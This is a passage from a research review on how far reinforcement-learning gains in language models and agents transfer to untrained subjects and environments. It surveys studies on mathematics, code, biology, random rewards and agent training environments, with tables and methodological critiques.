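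Average accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the subjects that each model's RL had covered and fell by 3.2 points in the others. Both averages are hard to interpret. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in their own subjects, and without two of the models, the average change in trained subjects is −0.2 points, which leaves no average gain that could transfer. Those two started from the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, which scored 0.5% and 5.0% on a set of beginner programming problems. The 3-billion version scored 67.3% on the same problems, so the larger ones were almost certainly giving answers in a format the test couldn't score.

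The average loss outside the trained subjects comes from three models, and without them the average is a gain of 1.3 points. One of the three fell from 64.2% to 7.1% on the table test, which has only two possible answers. Guessing would score about 50%, so a score this low suggests that the model gave unreadable answers.

Five of the 18 models are easier to compare because they all started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on examples of worked reasoning. DeepCoder, trained on code alone, gained 4.6 points on code and 4.0 on everything else, including 6.0 in finance and 3.1 in law. DeepScaleR, trained on mathematics alone, gained 5.4 points on mathematics and 1.7 on everything else. ZR1, trained on both, gained 2.8 points on those two subjects and lost 5.5 on the others. Because the starting model was the same, the choice of data and training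 method determined whether transfer was positive or negative.

Hu and colleagues also averaged the results by training and test subject. Models trained only on mathematics gained 2.2 points in mathematics and 4.8 in code. Those trained only on code gained 9.5 points in code and 15.4 in mathematics, although much of the mathematics gain comes from one of the two models with unreadable baselines. Models trained on mathematics, code or both lost 0.3 points on the knowledge tests.

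Models trained on neither mathematics nor code apparently gained 21.4 points in mathematics and 12.2 in code. One of them, an NVIDIA model whose RL covered instruction following, rose from 2.9% to 56.2% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. But its baseline was Meta's standard Llama model, not the version saved just before RL, so the gain includes the effect of everything NVIDIA did to the model. Such a large gain probably came from other stages of training.

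### Training on one subject at a time

To remove these complications, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with GRPO, each on 40,000 problems from one subject group. The table shows the change in average score in percentage points, with every test weighted equally.

| Trained on | Mathematics tests | Code tests | Knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +2.9 | +1.8 | −1.4 |
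| Code | −1.1 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| Knowledge | +1.7 | −0.8 | −2.8 |

Training on mathematics helped with code. Training on knowledge helped with mathematics, but training on code did not. Nothing helped with the knowledge tests. Hu and colleagues conclude that RL gains carry over to subjects where the reasoning follows a similar pattern and can vanish where it doesn't.

The mathematics-trained copy's net loss on the knowledge tests came from finance, where it fell 7.3 points. Its average on the other four tests didn't change. Its legal score moved from 58.6% to 58.5%. In medicine it gained 2.0 points on one test and lost 2.8 on the other, where the starting model scored only 26.1%. With so little medical knowledge in the model, better reasoning would have few chances to raise its score. Outside finance, the experiment found a lack of transfer more than damage.

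The overall result also depends on how the tests are weighted. Hu and colleagues weight each test by its number of questions, which gives the mathematics-trained copy a loss of 1.8 points outside mathematics. Weighting every test equally gives a gain of 0.5 points. Both changes are small compared with the differences between two mathematics runs scored after the same single pass through the data. The longer run scored 14.5 points lower on one mathematics test and 8.7 points higher on another.

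The knowledge-trained copy clearly learned something, since its average reward during training rose by 71%, but it got worse at its own subject group. Its training questions came from a broad mix of academic subjects, while the tests came from medicine, law, finance and table reading, so "knowledge" is too loose a category to count as one subject.

To measure how similar the subjects are, Hu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 of the test problems and had GPT-4o label each step of the solutions as planning, setting up, executing, checking and so on. They then compared how often each type of step occurred, using the Jeffreys divergence:

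$$J(P,Q) = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\,\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of step type $i$ in the two subjects, and subjects with identical shares score zero. The divergence was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge, and 0.69 between code and knowledge. These values fit the general idea that similarity helps transfer. But the measure is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why transfer ran from mathematics to code and from knowledge to mathematics, but not in reverse.

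Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics run with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. It gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere, a transfer ratio of about 0.2. They count this as confirmation because the gap between the two gains was about the same as before. However, the transfer was now positive. On the medical examination where the Qwen-based copy's score had fallen, the Llama model's score rose from 20.1% to 53.5%. The Llama model probably contained most of the medical knowledge before this training but failed to give usable answers.

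### Reinforcement learning or imitation

Huan and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion about RL. They audited more than 20 released reasoning models on mathematics, on other reasoning (science, coding, planning and medicine) and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. For a group of tests $g$, the Transferability Index mentioned earlier is

$$\text{TI}_g = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_g}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}$$

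where $\Delta R$ is the average relative gain, meaning each test's gain divided by its old score.

The paper reports the index for 15 models, nine trained by supervised fine-tuning and six by RL. On reasoning tasks outside mathematics, the index is positive for all six RL-trained models and eight of the nine fine-tuned models. On tasks that need little reasoning, it is positive for five of the RL-trained models and negative for all nine fine-tuned models. The paper's summary that most models fail to transfer their mathematics gains is therefore true of the low-reasoning tasks but not of reasoning in other subjects.

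Their controlled experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base, used earlier to illustrate the transfer ratio, shows the same split. RL on 47,000 mathematics problems raised the average on the low-reasoning tasks from 45.7 to 53.2. Fine-tuning on a larger model's solutions to the same problems lowered the average to 21.1 when the solutions included long thinking and to 29.0 when they didn't. The RL model's index for these tasks is 29, but about 88% of the relative gain behind it comes from one test of conversational questions, on which the base model had scored only 10%. Without that test, the index falls to about 5, so the experiment is much stronger evidence that RL preserved these abilities than that it improved them.

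Some of the apparent damage from fine-tuning probably comes from the tests. Alibaba's finished Qwen3-14B scored 90.5 on the instruction-following test with its thinking mode off and 42.9 with it on. The copy fine-tuned on long thinking scored 42.3. The tests can't explain all of the damage, though, because the copy fine-tuned without thinking did no better.

The experiment also changed two things at once, because the RL model learned from its own answers and a reward, while the fine-tuned models learned from another model's answers without a reward. In the version presented at ICML 2026, Huan and colleagues conclude that learning from the model's own answers is what matters, whether through RL or supervised learning. One supervised method is to sample a model's answers, keep the correct ones and train the model to imitate them.

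The original result seemed to show that practising for a reward builds general skill. The revised result supports a much narrower claim, that on-policy training transfers better than imitating another model. This may be largely because on-policy training disturbs the model's other abilities less, as the previous section explained. The revised result gives no reason to expect more transfer from RL environments than from other on-policy methods.

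### Changed rules and unfamiliar biology

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) gave this line of research its best-known slogan, but it tested transfer between much more similar tasks. The researchers briefly fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that can read images, then continued with either RL or more fine-tuning. One task was a card game in which the model combines four card values to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task was street navigation, trained with compass directions and tested with "left" and "right".

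| Test, in text form | Before | After RL | After more fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, new values | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Navigation, new directions (per step) | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |

After fine-tuning, the model kept applying the old rule, which didn't happen with RL. But RL's gain in the card game was only 3.5 points, and it depended on letting the model retry after feedback from a checker. With the same computation, training with ten checks per problem improved performance under the new rule by 6.0 points, and training with one check improved it by 0.5. RL also failed entirely on a model without initial fine-tuning, and it could not fix one that had been fine-tuned too heavily. The slogan applies to how the two training methods handle a changed rule in a familiar task, and the study did not test transfer between subjects. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026)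 examines whether better-filtered fine-tuning data can close the gap.

Biology allows a harder test, because a new disease or species can involve different mechanisms even when the question has the same form. In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 100 models by attaching small language models to specialised models of DNA, gene activity or proteins. They held back some molecular pathways, one disease (a liver cancer) and two species for testing.

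More fine-tuning on the DNA task raised one model's accuracy on familiar pathways from about 68% to 90%. Its accuracy on unseen pathways peaked at about 73% after two to four passes through the data, then fell back to 68% by 32 passes. RL after fine-tuning improved accuracy on both familiar and unseen pathways. In one run on choosing drug targets, extending RL from one pass to 16 added 8 points on familiar diseases and 15 on the unseen one.

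Fesser and colleagues also divided eight training passes between fine-tuning and RL. Fine-tuning for one to three passes and then using RL for the rest generally gave the best results on unfamiliar biology. An RL pass takes more computation than a fine-tuning pass, so this doesn't show which mixture is the most efficient. The unseen cases belonged to task types that the models had practised, and the researchers graded only final answers. Some of the transfer may therefore come from shortcuts that happen to work across diseases.

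### Subjects that are common or rare in pretraining

Guru is a collection of 92,000 checkable problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting what a program will output) and questions about tables. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 base models on one subject at a time, using 3,000 problems from each, and tested them on all six (*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*).

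Performance on mathematics, code and science improved whichever subject the models had trained on. Performance on logic, simulation and tables improved mainly when the models trained on them directly. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is because the pretraining data contains a lot of the first group and much less of the second. This fits the controlled experiment with story settings described earlier, in which skill transferred to a second setting only if pretraining had included enough of that setting. But Cheng and colleagues inferred how much of each subject the pretraining data contained, because Alibaba has not published the data.

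Difficulty is a competing explanation, because within mathematics and code, training on other subjects raised scores on easy tests much more than on hard ones. It barely raised scores on the hardest tests in logic and simulation. A fair comparison would need easy tests in rare subjects and hard tests in common ones, matched by the base model's score. The study also kept the saved version of each model with the best average score across all the test tasks, which favours versions that happen to transfer well.

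Two practical 7-billion-parameter models trained only on mathematics scored 1.0 and 0.6 out of 100 on zebra puzzles, which ask the solver to work out from clues who lives in which house. A model of the same size trained on all of Guru scored 39.4. The Guru model also solved puzzles that its base model failed to solve in many attempts, so its improvement looks like more than sharpening, unlike the mathematics results in the previous section.

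Harder training problems can reduce transfer. When Cheng and colleagues replaced a broad set of mathematics problems with mostly difficult ones, the score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.8 to 21.7, but the score on HumanEval, an easy programming test, fell from 82.3 to 73.1. A developer that filters its data for the best mathematics score may lose some of the benefit in other subjects.

A model trained on all six subjects, with six times as much data in total, did about as well in each subject as a model trained on that subject alone, and sometimes better. When Hu and colleagues mixed three subject groups without increasing the total amount of data, the model gained 1.9 points in code but lost 3.6 in mathematics. These results suggest that subjects interfere little with one another, but that problems from one are a poor replacement for problems from another.

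### Improvement from random rewards

All of these studies treat a rise in scores as a sign that the model learned from the training tasks. Shao and colleagues undermined that assumption in 2025 by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, regardless of whether its answers were right. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Even for Qwen, most of the gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test.

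Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the changes they cause in a model should cancel out on average. One proposed reason that they don't is clipping, which stops an update from raising or lowering a token's probability by more than about 20% of its previous value. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20%, because that would exceed 1, but it can fall by 20%. Clipping therefore limits only the decreases for likely tokens, and the model drifts towards what it already tends to do. For Qwen's mathematics models, this includes reasoning in the style of computer code, which happens to help on these problems.

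Memorised answers are another possible cause. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems from memory, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with random rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. On a test without memorised problems, only correct rewards produced stable gains. However, other experiments have found gains on models outside the Qwen family, and the clipping effect was calculated to be too weak to matter. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open.

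Results also depend on the prompt. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the starting scores of Qwen's mathematics models can shift substantially with the prompt's format. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of meaningless tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether a mathematics instruction came before the string, so the instruction can bring out useful behaviour that random updates then strengthen.

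These findings weaken the evidence for transfer into mathematics in particular. If a Qwen model trains on logic puzzles and gains 15 points on MATH-500, it may have learned something from the puzzles, but random rewards might have produced the same gain. A simple control is to repeat the run on the same puzzles with random rewards and subtract the gain from that second run. In the original experiment, the same subtraction leaves 29.1 − 21.4 = 7.7 points that depended on rewarding the right answers. None of the cross-subject studies above reports such a control.

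The problem is widespread because so much of this research uses Qwen. Every training run in the Guru study started from a Qwen2.5 model, and the controlled experiment by Huan and colleagues used Qwen3. In the Guru study, mathematics improved whatever the model trained on. This would be expected if mathematics scores in Qwen models rise easily under almost any training, so it is weaker evidence that RL on other subjects teaches mathematics. The random-reward findings do not explain why logic puzzles failed to improve without direct practice, so that part of the Guru result is more reliable.

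### Why the results seem to conflict

The table compares the main training experiments by starting model and distance, leaving aside the comparison of released models.

| Study | Starting model | Untrained tasks | Change on untrained tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Llama, briefly fine-tuned | Same task, changed rule | +3 to +11 points |
| Fesser and colleagues | Small Qwen and Gemma models, fine-tuned | Same task, unseen biology | About +5 to +15 points |
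| Cheng and colleagues (Guru) | Qwen2.5 base models | New subjects | Clear gains in common subjects, little in rare ones |
| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B base model | New subjects | +20.8 on other reasoning, +7.6 on low-reasoning tasks |
| Hu and colleagues, mathematics run | 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, fine-tuned on reasoning | New subjects | +1.8 in code, −1.4 on knowledge tests |

The sharpest conflict is between the last two rows, since both studies trained on mathematics and tested on other subjects. Huan and colleagues started from a base model that had not yet learned to answer in the expected format or to reason at length. RL on almost any subject can teach these habits, which raise scores in nearly every subject. Hu and colleagues started from a model that had already learned them from DeepSeek's worked examples. The skills it had left to learn were more specific to each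 subject, and its scores on tests of the trained subject rose by only 2.9 points, compared with 26.2 for Huan and colleagues.

If this explanation is right, transfer is high early in post-training and falls once a model has acquired the general habits. A frontier developer that adds another environment to an already well-trained model is closer to the situation in Hu and colleagues' study, so the large early transfer would be a poor guide to the value of that environment. Researchers could test the explanation by running the same mathematics training on several saved versions of one model, from raw to fully post-trained, but none of these studies did so.

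### What small open models can show about frontier training

Experiments on small models can refute sweeping claims. It is hard to explain DeepCoder's gains in law and finance if every task needs its own training, or the zebra puzzle results if training on mathematics is enough. Researchers can also run controls on small models that would be too expensive on frontier models, such as training several copies on different subjects.

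We can't infer a frontier model's transfer ratio from these experiments. Hu and colleagues trained for 625 steps on eight GPUs, and the Guru study covered six subjects. Frontier developers use far more computation and a wider range of tasks, and a habit that helps with hundreds of kinds of task may be more general than one learned from mathematics alone. Frontier models also know much more medicine and law, so they can apply better reasoning to more knowledge. Both differences suggest that small-model experiments underestimate transfer. However, easy gains from fixing answer formats could make these experiments overestimate it, since frontier models have already made those gains.

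So far, the pattern has not changed with model size. The Guru results were much the same at 7 and 32 billion parameters, and in the biology study stronger starting models scored higher but responded to fine-tuning and RL in the same way. This is modest evidence, because even the largest of these models is small by frontier standards. The tests also consist mostly of questions a model can answer in a single response, whereas much of the work developers now train for takes many steps.

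## Experiments with agents in unfamiliar environments

An agent reads a situation, issues a command, reads the result and issues the next command. Transfer is harder for agents than for question answering because a new environment can change the subject, the available commands and what information is hidden. Medical and algebra questions differ in subject but are presented and answered in much the same way. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, an agent told to put two knives in a drawer sees a list of cabinets and drawers but not their contents, so it has to go and look. In WebShop, a simulated online store, an agent has to write search queries and click through product pages.

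Small weaknesses also compound over many steps. If unfamiliar commands lower an agent's reliability from 95% to 90% per step, its chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake falls from 36% to 12%. An agent can therefore transfer most of a skill to a new environment and still fail most of its tasks there.

### Training in one environment and testing in others

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in one environment at a time and tested it in three others. The four environments were ALFWorld, WebShop, Sokoban (a puzzle in which the player pushes a box onto a target) and SciWorld (a simulated laboratory where a task might be to find out whether an unknown substance conducts electricity). Each run lasted 150 steps of GRPO. The team averaged the last four saved versions and repeated every experiment three times.

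The original Llama model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, which would have left nothing to measure, so the team prepared two starting models. One was trained briefly with RL on WebShop. The other was trained with supervised fine-tuning on expert demonstrations from SciWorld, mixed with a model's own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Starting model | Trained on | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
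|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short RL | Nothing further | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| Short RL | ALFWorld | 73.0 (trained) | 15.2 | 14.0 | – |
| Short RL | WebShop | 10.8 | 58.0 (trained) | 12.8 | – |
| Short RL | Sokoban | 20.5 | 15.0 | 48.5 (trained) | – |
| Fine-tuned | Nothing further | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| Fine-tuned | ALFWorld | 82.5 (trained) | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Fine-tuned | WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 (trained) | 9.0 | 13.8 |
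| Fine-tuned | Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 (trained) | 13.0 |
| Fine-tuned | SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 (trained) |

With the fine-tuned starting model, all 12 scores in untrained environments fell. The average gain in the trained environment was 36 points and the average loss elsewhere was a little over 4, a transfer ratio of about −0.12.

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, found slightly more transfer in two Qwen2.5 models. They used ALFWorld, WebShop and three other environments: SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items in a game) and BabyAI (moving around a grid). On average, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 41.5 points in the environment it was trained in and 3.4 in the others, a ratio of 0.08. The ratio for the 3-billion-parameter model was 0.07. Both studies found much less transfer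 than the mathematics experiment by Huan and colleagues, where the ratios were 0.36 to 0.80.

The two studies disagree on whether transfer is positive or negative, probably partly because Liu and colleagues' starting models had already been trained on WebShop and could lose skills specific to it. Training on ALFWorld cut the WebShop score of their short-RL model from 34.4% to 15.2%. The same kind of training raised the larger Qwen model's WebShop score from 28.6% to 34.3%.

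Some individual effects were large, even though the averages were small. Training on SearchQA raised the larger Qwen model's WebShop score by 18.5 points. Before training, the agent tended to paste the entire shopping request into the search box. Afterwards it searched for the key details, which both environments require. Training on BabyAI cut the same model's WebShop score from 28.6% to 10.3%. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to the list of valid actions that BabyAI supplies at every step, which the agent may have learned to depend on. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same training raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.3% to 28.4%.

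Within one environment, transfer was strong. After training only on easy WebShop tasks, the larger model solved 77.5% of the hard ones, up from 17.4%. So the agents learned how to work in a particular environment rather than just memorising tasks, but most of what they learned didn't help them in other environments.

### Which environments transfer best

Liu and colleagues found that training on SciWorld or Sokoban harmed performance in other environments the least, while training on ALFWorld harmed it the most. They attribute the difference to two properties of the training environment.

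State information richness is the amount of material the agent has to read to find what matters. A WebShop results page may list ten shirts with codes, prices and long names, with at most one that fits the request, while ALFWorld describes a room with a short list of furniture. The team measured richness as the average number of characters per state, which was 1,572 in ALFWorld and between 2,851 and 3,114 in the other environments.

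Planning complexity is how hard it is to put together a long sequence of actions that depend on one another. In Sokoban, a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out, so the player has to think several moves ahead. A WebShop agent can look at one product, go back and try the next. The measure was the average number of steps per attempt, with every failure counted as 50 steps. The average was 33.9 for WebShop and between 42.0 and 44.0 for the other environments.

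The realism of the training environment seemed to matter less. ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve moving between rooms and handling objects, yet the model trained on Sokoban scored higher on SciWorld (13.0%) than the model trained on ALFWorld (10.0%).

These measures are rough. The paper's example of a Sokoban state is about 3,000 characters long, but only about 400 of those describe positions on the board, and most of the rest is rules and instructions that never change. The step count mainly reflects how often the model fails. If it solved about 14% of the Sokoban puzzles, as in the table, an average of 44.0 steps implies that its successful attempts took only about seven moves. With only four environments, many other properties would fit the ranking equally well.

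One such property is how much the model learned. For ALFWorld, Sokoban and SciWorld, the average loss in other environments was 10% to 11% of the gain in the trained environment, so ALFWorld may look worst only because the model improved most there. Liu and colleagues checked this by training on Sokoban for twice as long, until its gain exceeded ALFWorld's. The Sokoban model still scored higher than the ALFWorld model on WebShop (36.9% against 30.5%), but no longer did on SciWorld (9.7% against 10.0%).

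They also tested richness more directly by adding irrelevant text to half of the training attempts. An ALFWorld agent might read that there was a cracked mug near the sink, and a WebShop agent saw advertisements for clothes it had not asked about. Scores in untrained environments rose in 11 of 15 comparisons, by an average of 2.8 points across all 15. This is better evidence than the ranking because the tasks, commands and rewards stayed the same. But 14 of the 15 scores were still below those of the starting model, so the technique mostly reduced forgetting. It may also work by teaching the agent to ignore noise, which is a narrower skill than handling a complicated situation.

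### Fine-tuning and step-by-step thinking

Fine-tuning on an environment before RL helped preserve performance there when RL used a different environment. When Liu and colleagues trained on Sokoban, the short-RL model's WebShop score fell from 34.4% to 15.0%, while the fine-tuned model's fell only from 38.3% to 34.0%. The WebShop examples in the fine-tuning data were a model's own attempts, not filtered for success, so exposure to the environment seems to have been enough to limit the drop.

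Performance became more fragile in environments outside the fine-tuning data. Training on WebShop barely changed the short-RL model's Sokoban score but lowered the fine-tuned model's from 14.1% to 9.0%. Sokoban was the only environment left out, so this finding rests on very few comparisons. If it holds more generally, developers whose midtraining covers many kinds of agent work will see less forgetting than these experiments suggest, except on work the midtraining missed.

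Liu and colleagues also trained agents to issue commands without first reasoning in writing. In one ALFWorld run, this raised success in the trained environment from 73.0% to 77.0%. In untrained environments, success fell in 13 of the 17 reported comparisons. The worst case was the fine-tuned model trained on ALFWorld, which scored 30.5% on WebShop with reasoning and 1.0% without it. An agent that doesn't reason can learn fixed responses to familiar situations, such as always going to a particular kind of cupboard, and these fail elsewhere. But the agents also couldn't reason in writing during the tests, which may explain some of the loss.

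### Learning an environment on the job

An agent that can learn how a new environment works depends less on already having the right skills for it. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, tried to train this ability directly. Ordinary RL presents each task separately, but their method gives the model a sequence of tasks in one environment. After each task, the model writes itself a hint that it can read during the next.

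Their simplest environment, FrozenLake-Obscure, is a grid with holes to avoid and a goal to reach. The agent moves by choosing A, B, C or D, but the direction each letter stands for changes from one environment to the next. An agent surrounded by holes on three sides has a 75% chance of falling in on its first move, however well it reasons. It can only do better by finding out what the letters mean and writing that down for later tasks.

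The reward has to make such discoveries worthwhile. With $S$ tasks numbered from 0, the attempt at task $j$ gets credit for its own reward and for those that follow:

$$R_j = \frac{1}{S-j}\sum_{\ell=j}^{S-1} r_\ell$$

Suppose the agent falls into a hole on the first of four tasks, learns what two letters mean, and then solves the other three. The failed first attempt gets a credit of 0.75. Training compares this credit with those of other attempts at the same position in the sequence.

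Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on sequences of four tasks. Its success rate rose from 18% to 45% on the first task and from 28% to 76% on the fourth. The gap between the first and fourth tasks grew from 10 points to 31, so the model had learned to use its experience from earlier tasks as well as to play the game better. The improvement carried over to larger grids and to sequences of eight tasks.

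The team also tested the model in two kinds of environment it had not trained on. In Alchemy-Random, the agent has to produce a target substance by combining others, using recipes that differ in every environment. In TerminalSimulator, it carries out file operations on a simulated computer. Performance improved in both after training on FrozenLake-Obscure alone. However, agents in TerminalSimulator did no better on later tasks than on earlier ones, probably because the tasks in a sequence were largely unrelated. The gain in TerminalSimulator must have come from something other than carrying information between tasks, and Chen and colleagues advise caution about it.

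A larger version of the experiment trained Qwen3.6-27B on simulated problems in science and engineering, such as inferring a physical system's equation from measurements. The trained model roughly matched Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max running at low reasoning effort. The tests used new settings and longer sequences, but the same three kinds of environment as the training. The result shows that the ability can be trained in a more capable model, but provides little evidence about how far it transfers.

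### More environments or more varied ones

Xi and colleagues and Liu and colleagues mostly trained on a single environment, whereas a developer can use hundreds or thousands. *RLVE* (2025) trained four small models on collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments and tested them on 50 others. All four models became more accurate with each larger collection. Since a single environment could generate unlimited problems, the improvement came from the variety of environments rather than the amount of data. The environments were problems such as Sudoku and list sorting, which a model answers in one response, so the result may not carry over to agents.

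The same project trained NVIDIA's ProRL model on 400 such environments after it had stopped improving on its original data. The model gained 3.4 points on six standard tests of mathematics, code and logic, while continued training on the original data gained 0.5 points and used over three times as much compute. Unfamiliar tasks therefore gave a modest benefit even to a model that had already had extensive RL, although the previous section suggested that transfer shrinks once a model has learned general habits. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) likewise found that a Llama model did better on mathematics after training on four kinds of generated coding exercise than on a larger set of real programming problems.

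*Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) covers the widest range of training environments for agents. To build them, a language model collected data from the web, turned it into databases with working tools, and wrote tasks along with ways to check the results. Qwen3-8B's average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% without training on these environments to 38.5% after training on all 1,978. The gains were large up to 500 environments and smaller after that.

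The training helped less evenly than that average suggests. One test, web search, rose from 7% to 47% and accounts for about half of the total gain. We also can't attribute the whole gain to RL, because the starting score is for plain Qwen3-8B, while the finished agent had imitated 40,000 attempts by a stronger model before RL began. On a set of tests using real software, the agent improved from 4.8% to 19.1% on database work, which closely resembles its training, but stayed at 4.0% on controlling a web browser.

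*EnvScaler* (2026) reports similarly uneven results from generated environments. After supervised fine-tuning on them, three models gained an average of 11.6 points on one test of tool use but only 4.3 on Tau-Bench, which simulates customer service. Adding environments of one general type seems to help most with tasks of that type.

*DIVE* (2026) tested the effect of task variety separately from the number of tasks. It built tasks around 373 real tools for finance, biology, medicine and academic research, running the tools first and then writing questions that the results could answer. Without RL, fine-tuning on 12,000 tasks from all four fields gave better results on unfamiliar tests than fine-tuning on 48,000 web-research tasks. In the full recipe, fine-tuning raised the average on nine unfamiliar benchmarks by 16.2 points and RL added another 6.0. The finished agent fixed 18.3% of the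 software faults in one benchmark, almost as many as an agent trained specifically for software work (19.5%). An agent specialised in web search fixed 7.0%, fewer than the untrained model's 10.8%.

The clearest evidence against simply adding training environments comes from agents that work from images. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) assembled 200 such environments and varied the number used for training while keeping total computing fixed. Performance did not improve steadily with more environments, but fluctuated. The paper then selected 30 environments that covered a wide range of abilities. The table shows results in environments not used for training, with single-response scores given as success rates and multi-step scores as rewards scaled to a common range.

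| Training environments | 4B model, single response | 4B model, multi-step | 8B model, single response | 8B model, multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 | 16.3 | 11.2 |
| All 200 | 17.6 | 8.3 | 19.6 | 12.5 |
| 30 sampled across categories | 17.9 | 7.1 | 20.8 | 9.5 |
| 30 selected for varied abilities | 21.0 | 12.2 | 23.2 | 17.0 |

The team also avoided selecting environments that interfere with one another. For two environments $i$ and $j$, they computed the directions $g_i$ and $g_j$ in which each would push the model's parameters, then the cosine of the angle between them. If $\cos(g_i, g_j)$ is negative, a small update that helps in one environment tends to hurt in the other. Removing this check lowered the smaller model's multi-step score from 12.2 to 6.8, below its score before training.

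Interference was much weaker when Zhu and colleagues replaced the images with text descriptions. Training one model on a mixture of environments, instead of a separate model for each, lowered the average score by 10.7% with images and by 1.3% with text. Because total computing was fixed, the model also trained less on each of the 200 environments, and the team acknowledges that some may have been undertrained. A developer with more computing could see a steadier rise.

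### The XLand precedent

DeepMind trained agents in a wide range of generated worlds before language models made such agents practical. Its 2021 report *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* describes XLand, a simulated 3D space in which a program generates landscapes, objects and games. An agent's goal might be to put a purple ball near a yellow pyramid while another player tries to prevent it. Each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, and the training process kept adjusting the games so they were neither too easy nor too hard.

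The agents earned at least some reward on nearly every generated test game that a human could play. They also made progress on hand-designed games kept out of training, including hide-and-seek and capture the flag. When stuck, they often experimented by moving objects around until something worked. With a short period of further training, they learned some difficult new games that an agent starting from scratch could not learn.

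Every test took place inside XLand, with the same physics, body, way of expressing goals and kinds of objects. The agents had no language and no knowledge of the world beyond the simulation, so they could not have used a spreadsheet or a website. Broad training had made them flexible only about the things that the generator varied.

Language models partly avoid this limit because pretraining teaches them about websites, laboratories and kitchens before any RL. But the features that the generator holds fixed are still a problem. The 50 test environments in *RLVE* came from the same collection as the training ones, and a thousand generated databases may all have similar tools. The number of environments can therefore make training look more varied than it is.

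### Building environments for an unknown task

A developer who doesn't know what task a model will eventually face should add a new kind of tool or problem to its training before adding more tasks of a kind already covered. This is the best-supported advice because it agrees with results on puzzles, tool use and images. However, the evidence comes from models of at most 8 billion parameters, and some of it comes from fine-tuning instead of RL.

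The builder should also keep some environments out of training and test on them throughout. These should differ from the training environments in commands and feedback as well as subject. Ideally they should also come from a different source, because environments from the same generator share any features it doesn't vary. If scores on the held-out environments start falling while training scores rise, the training mixture needs to change. Keeping step-by-step reasoning switched on and adding some irrelevant detail are easy precautions, with modest evidence behind them. Choosing environments for their length or planning difficulty is more speculative, because the evidence for it is a ranking of four environments.

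In these experiments, training on other tasks helped far less than training on the target task. In Xi and colleagues' study, the larger model solved 26.6% of ALFWorld tasks before training. Training on any one of the other environments raised this to 31.5% at best, while training on ALFWorld raised it to 92.0%. Adding a new environment later did little harm to performance on the earlier one. A model trained on WebShop and then TextCraft scored 82.5% on TextCraft, and its WebShop score fell only from 86.5% to 86.3%. For small agents like these, developers who can wait until they know the task will usually get better results by building an environment for it then.

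## How frontier models perform on tasks they were probably not trained for

Frontier models may transfer better than the small models used in most of the agent experiments, but outsiders struggle to check this because developers do not publish their training tasks. Anthropic alone has thousands of RL environments, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report.

Even if a model succeeded at a task it had certainly never practised, the success would be hard to attribute to RL. Each new model tends to have better pretraining, more RL and more time to think than the last, and any of the three could explain the result. Recent models are especially hard to interpret. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss (a measure of how badly a base model predicts unseen text) has fallen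 about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. The best natural comparison is therefore between two older models, GPT-4o and o3.

### GPT-4o and o3

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) presented the data and argued that other training methods mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining creates. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's reply, argued that pretraining loss does not depend on RL, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code.

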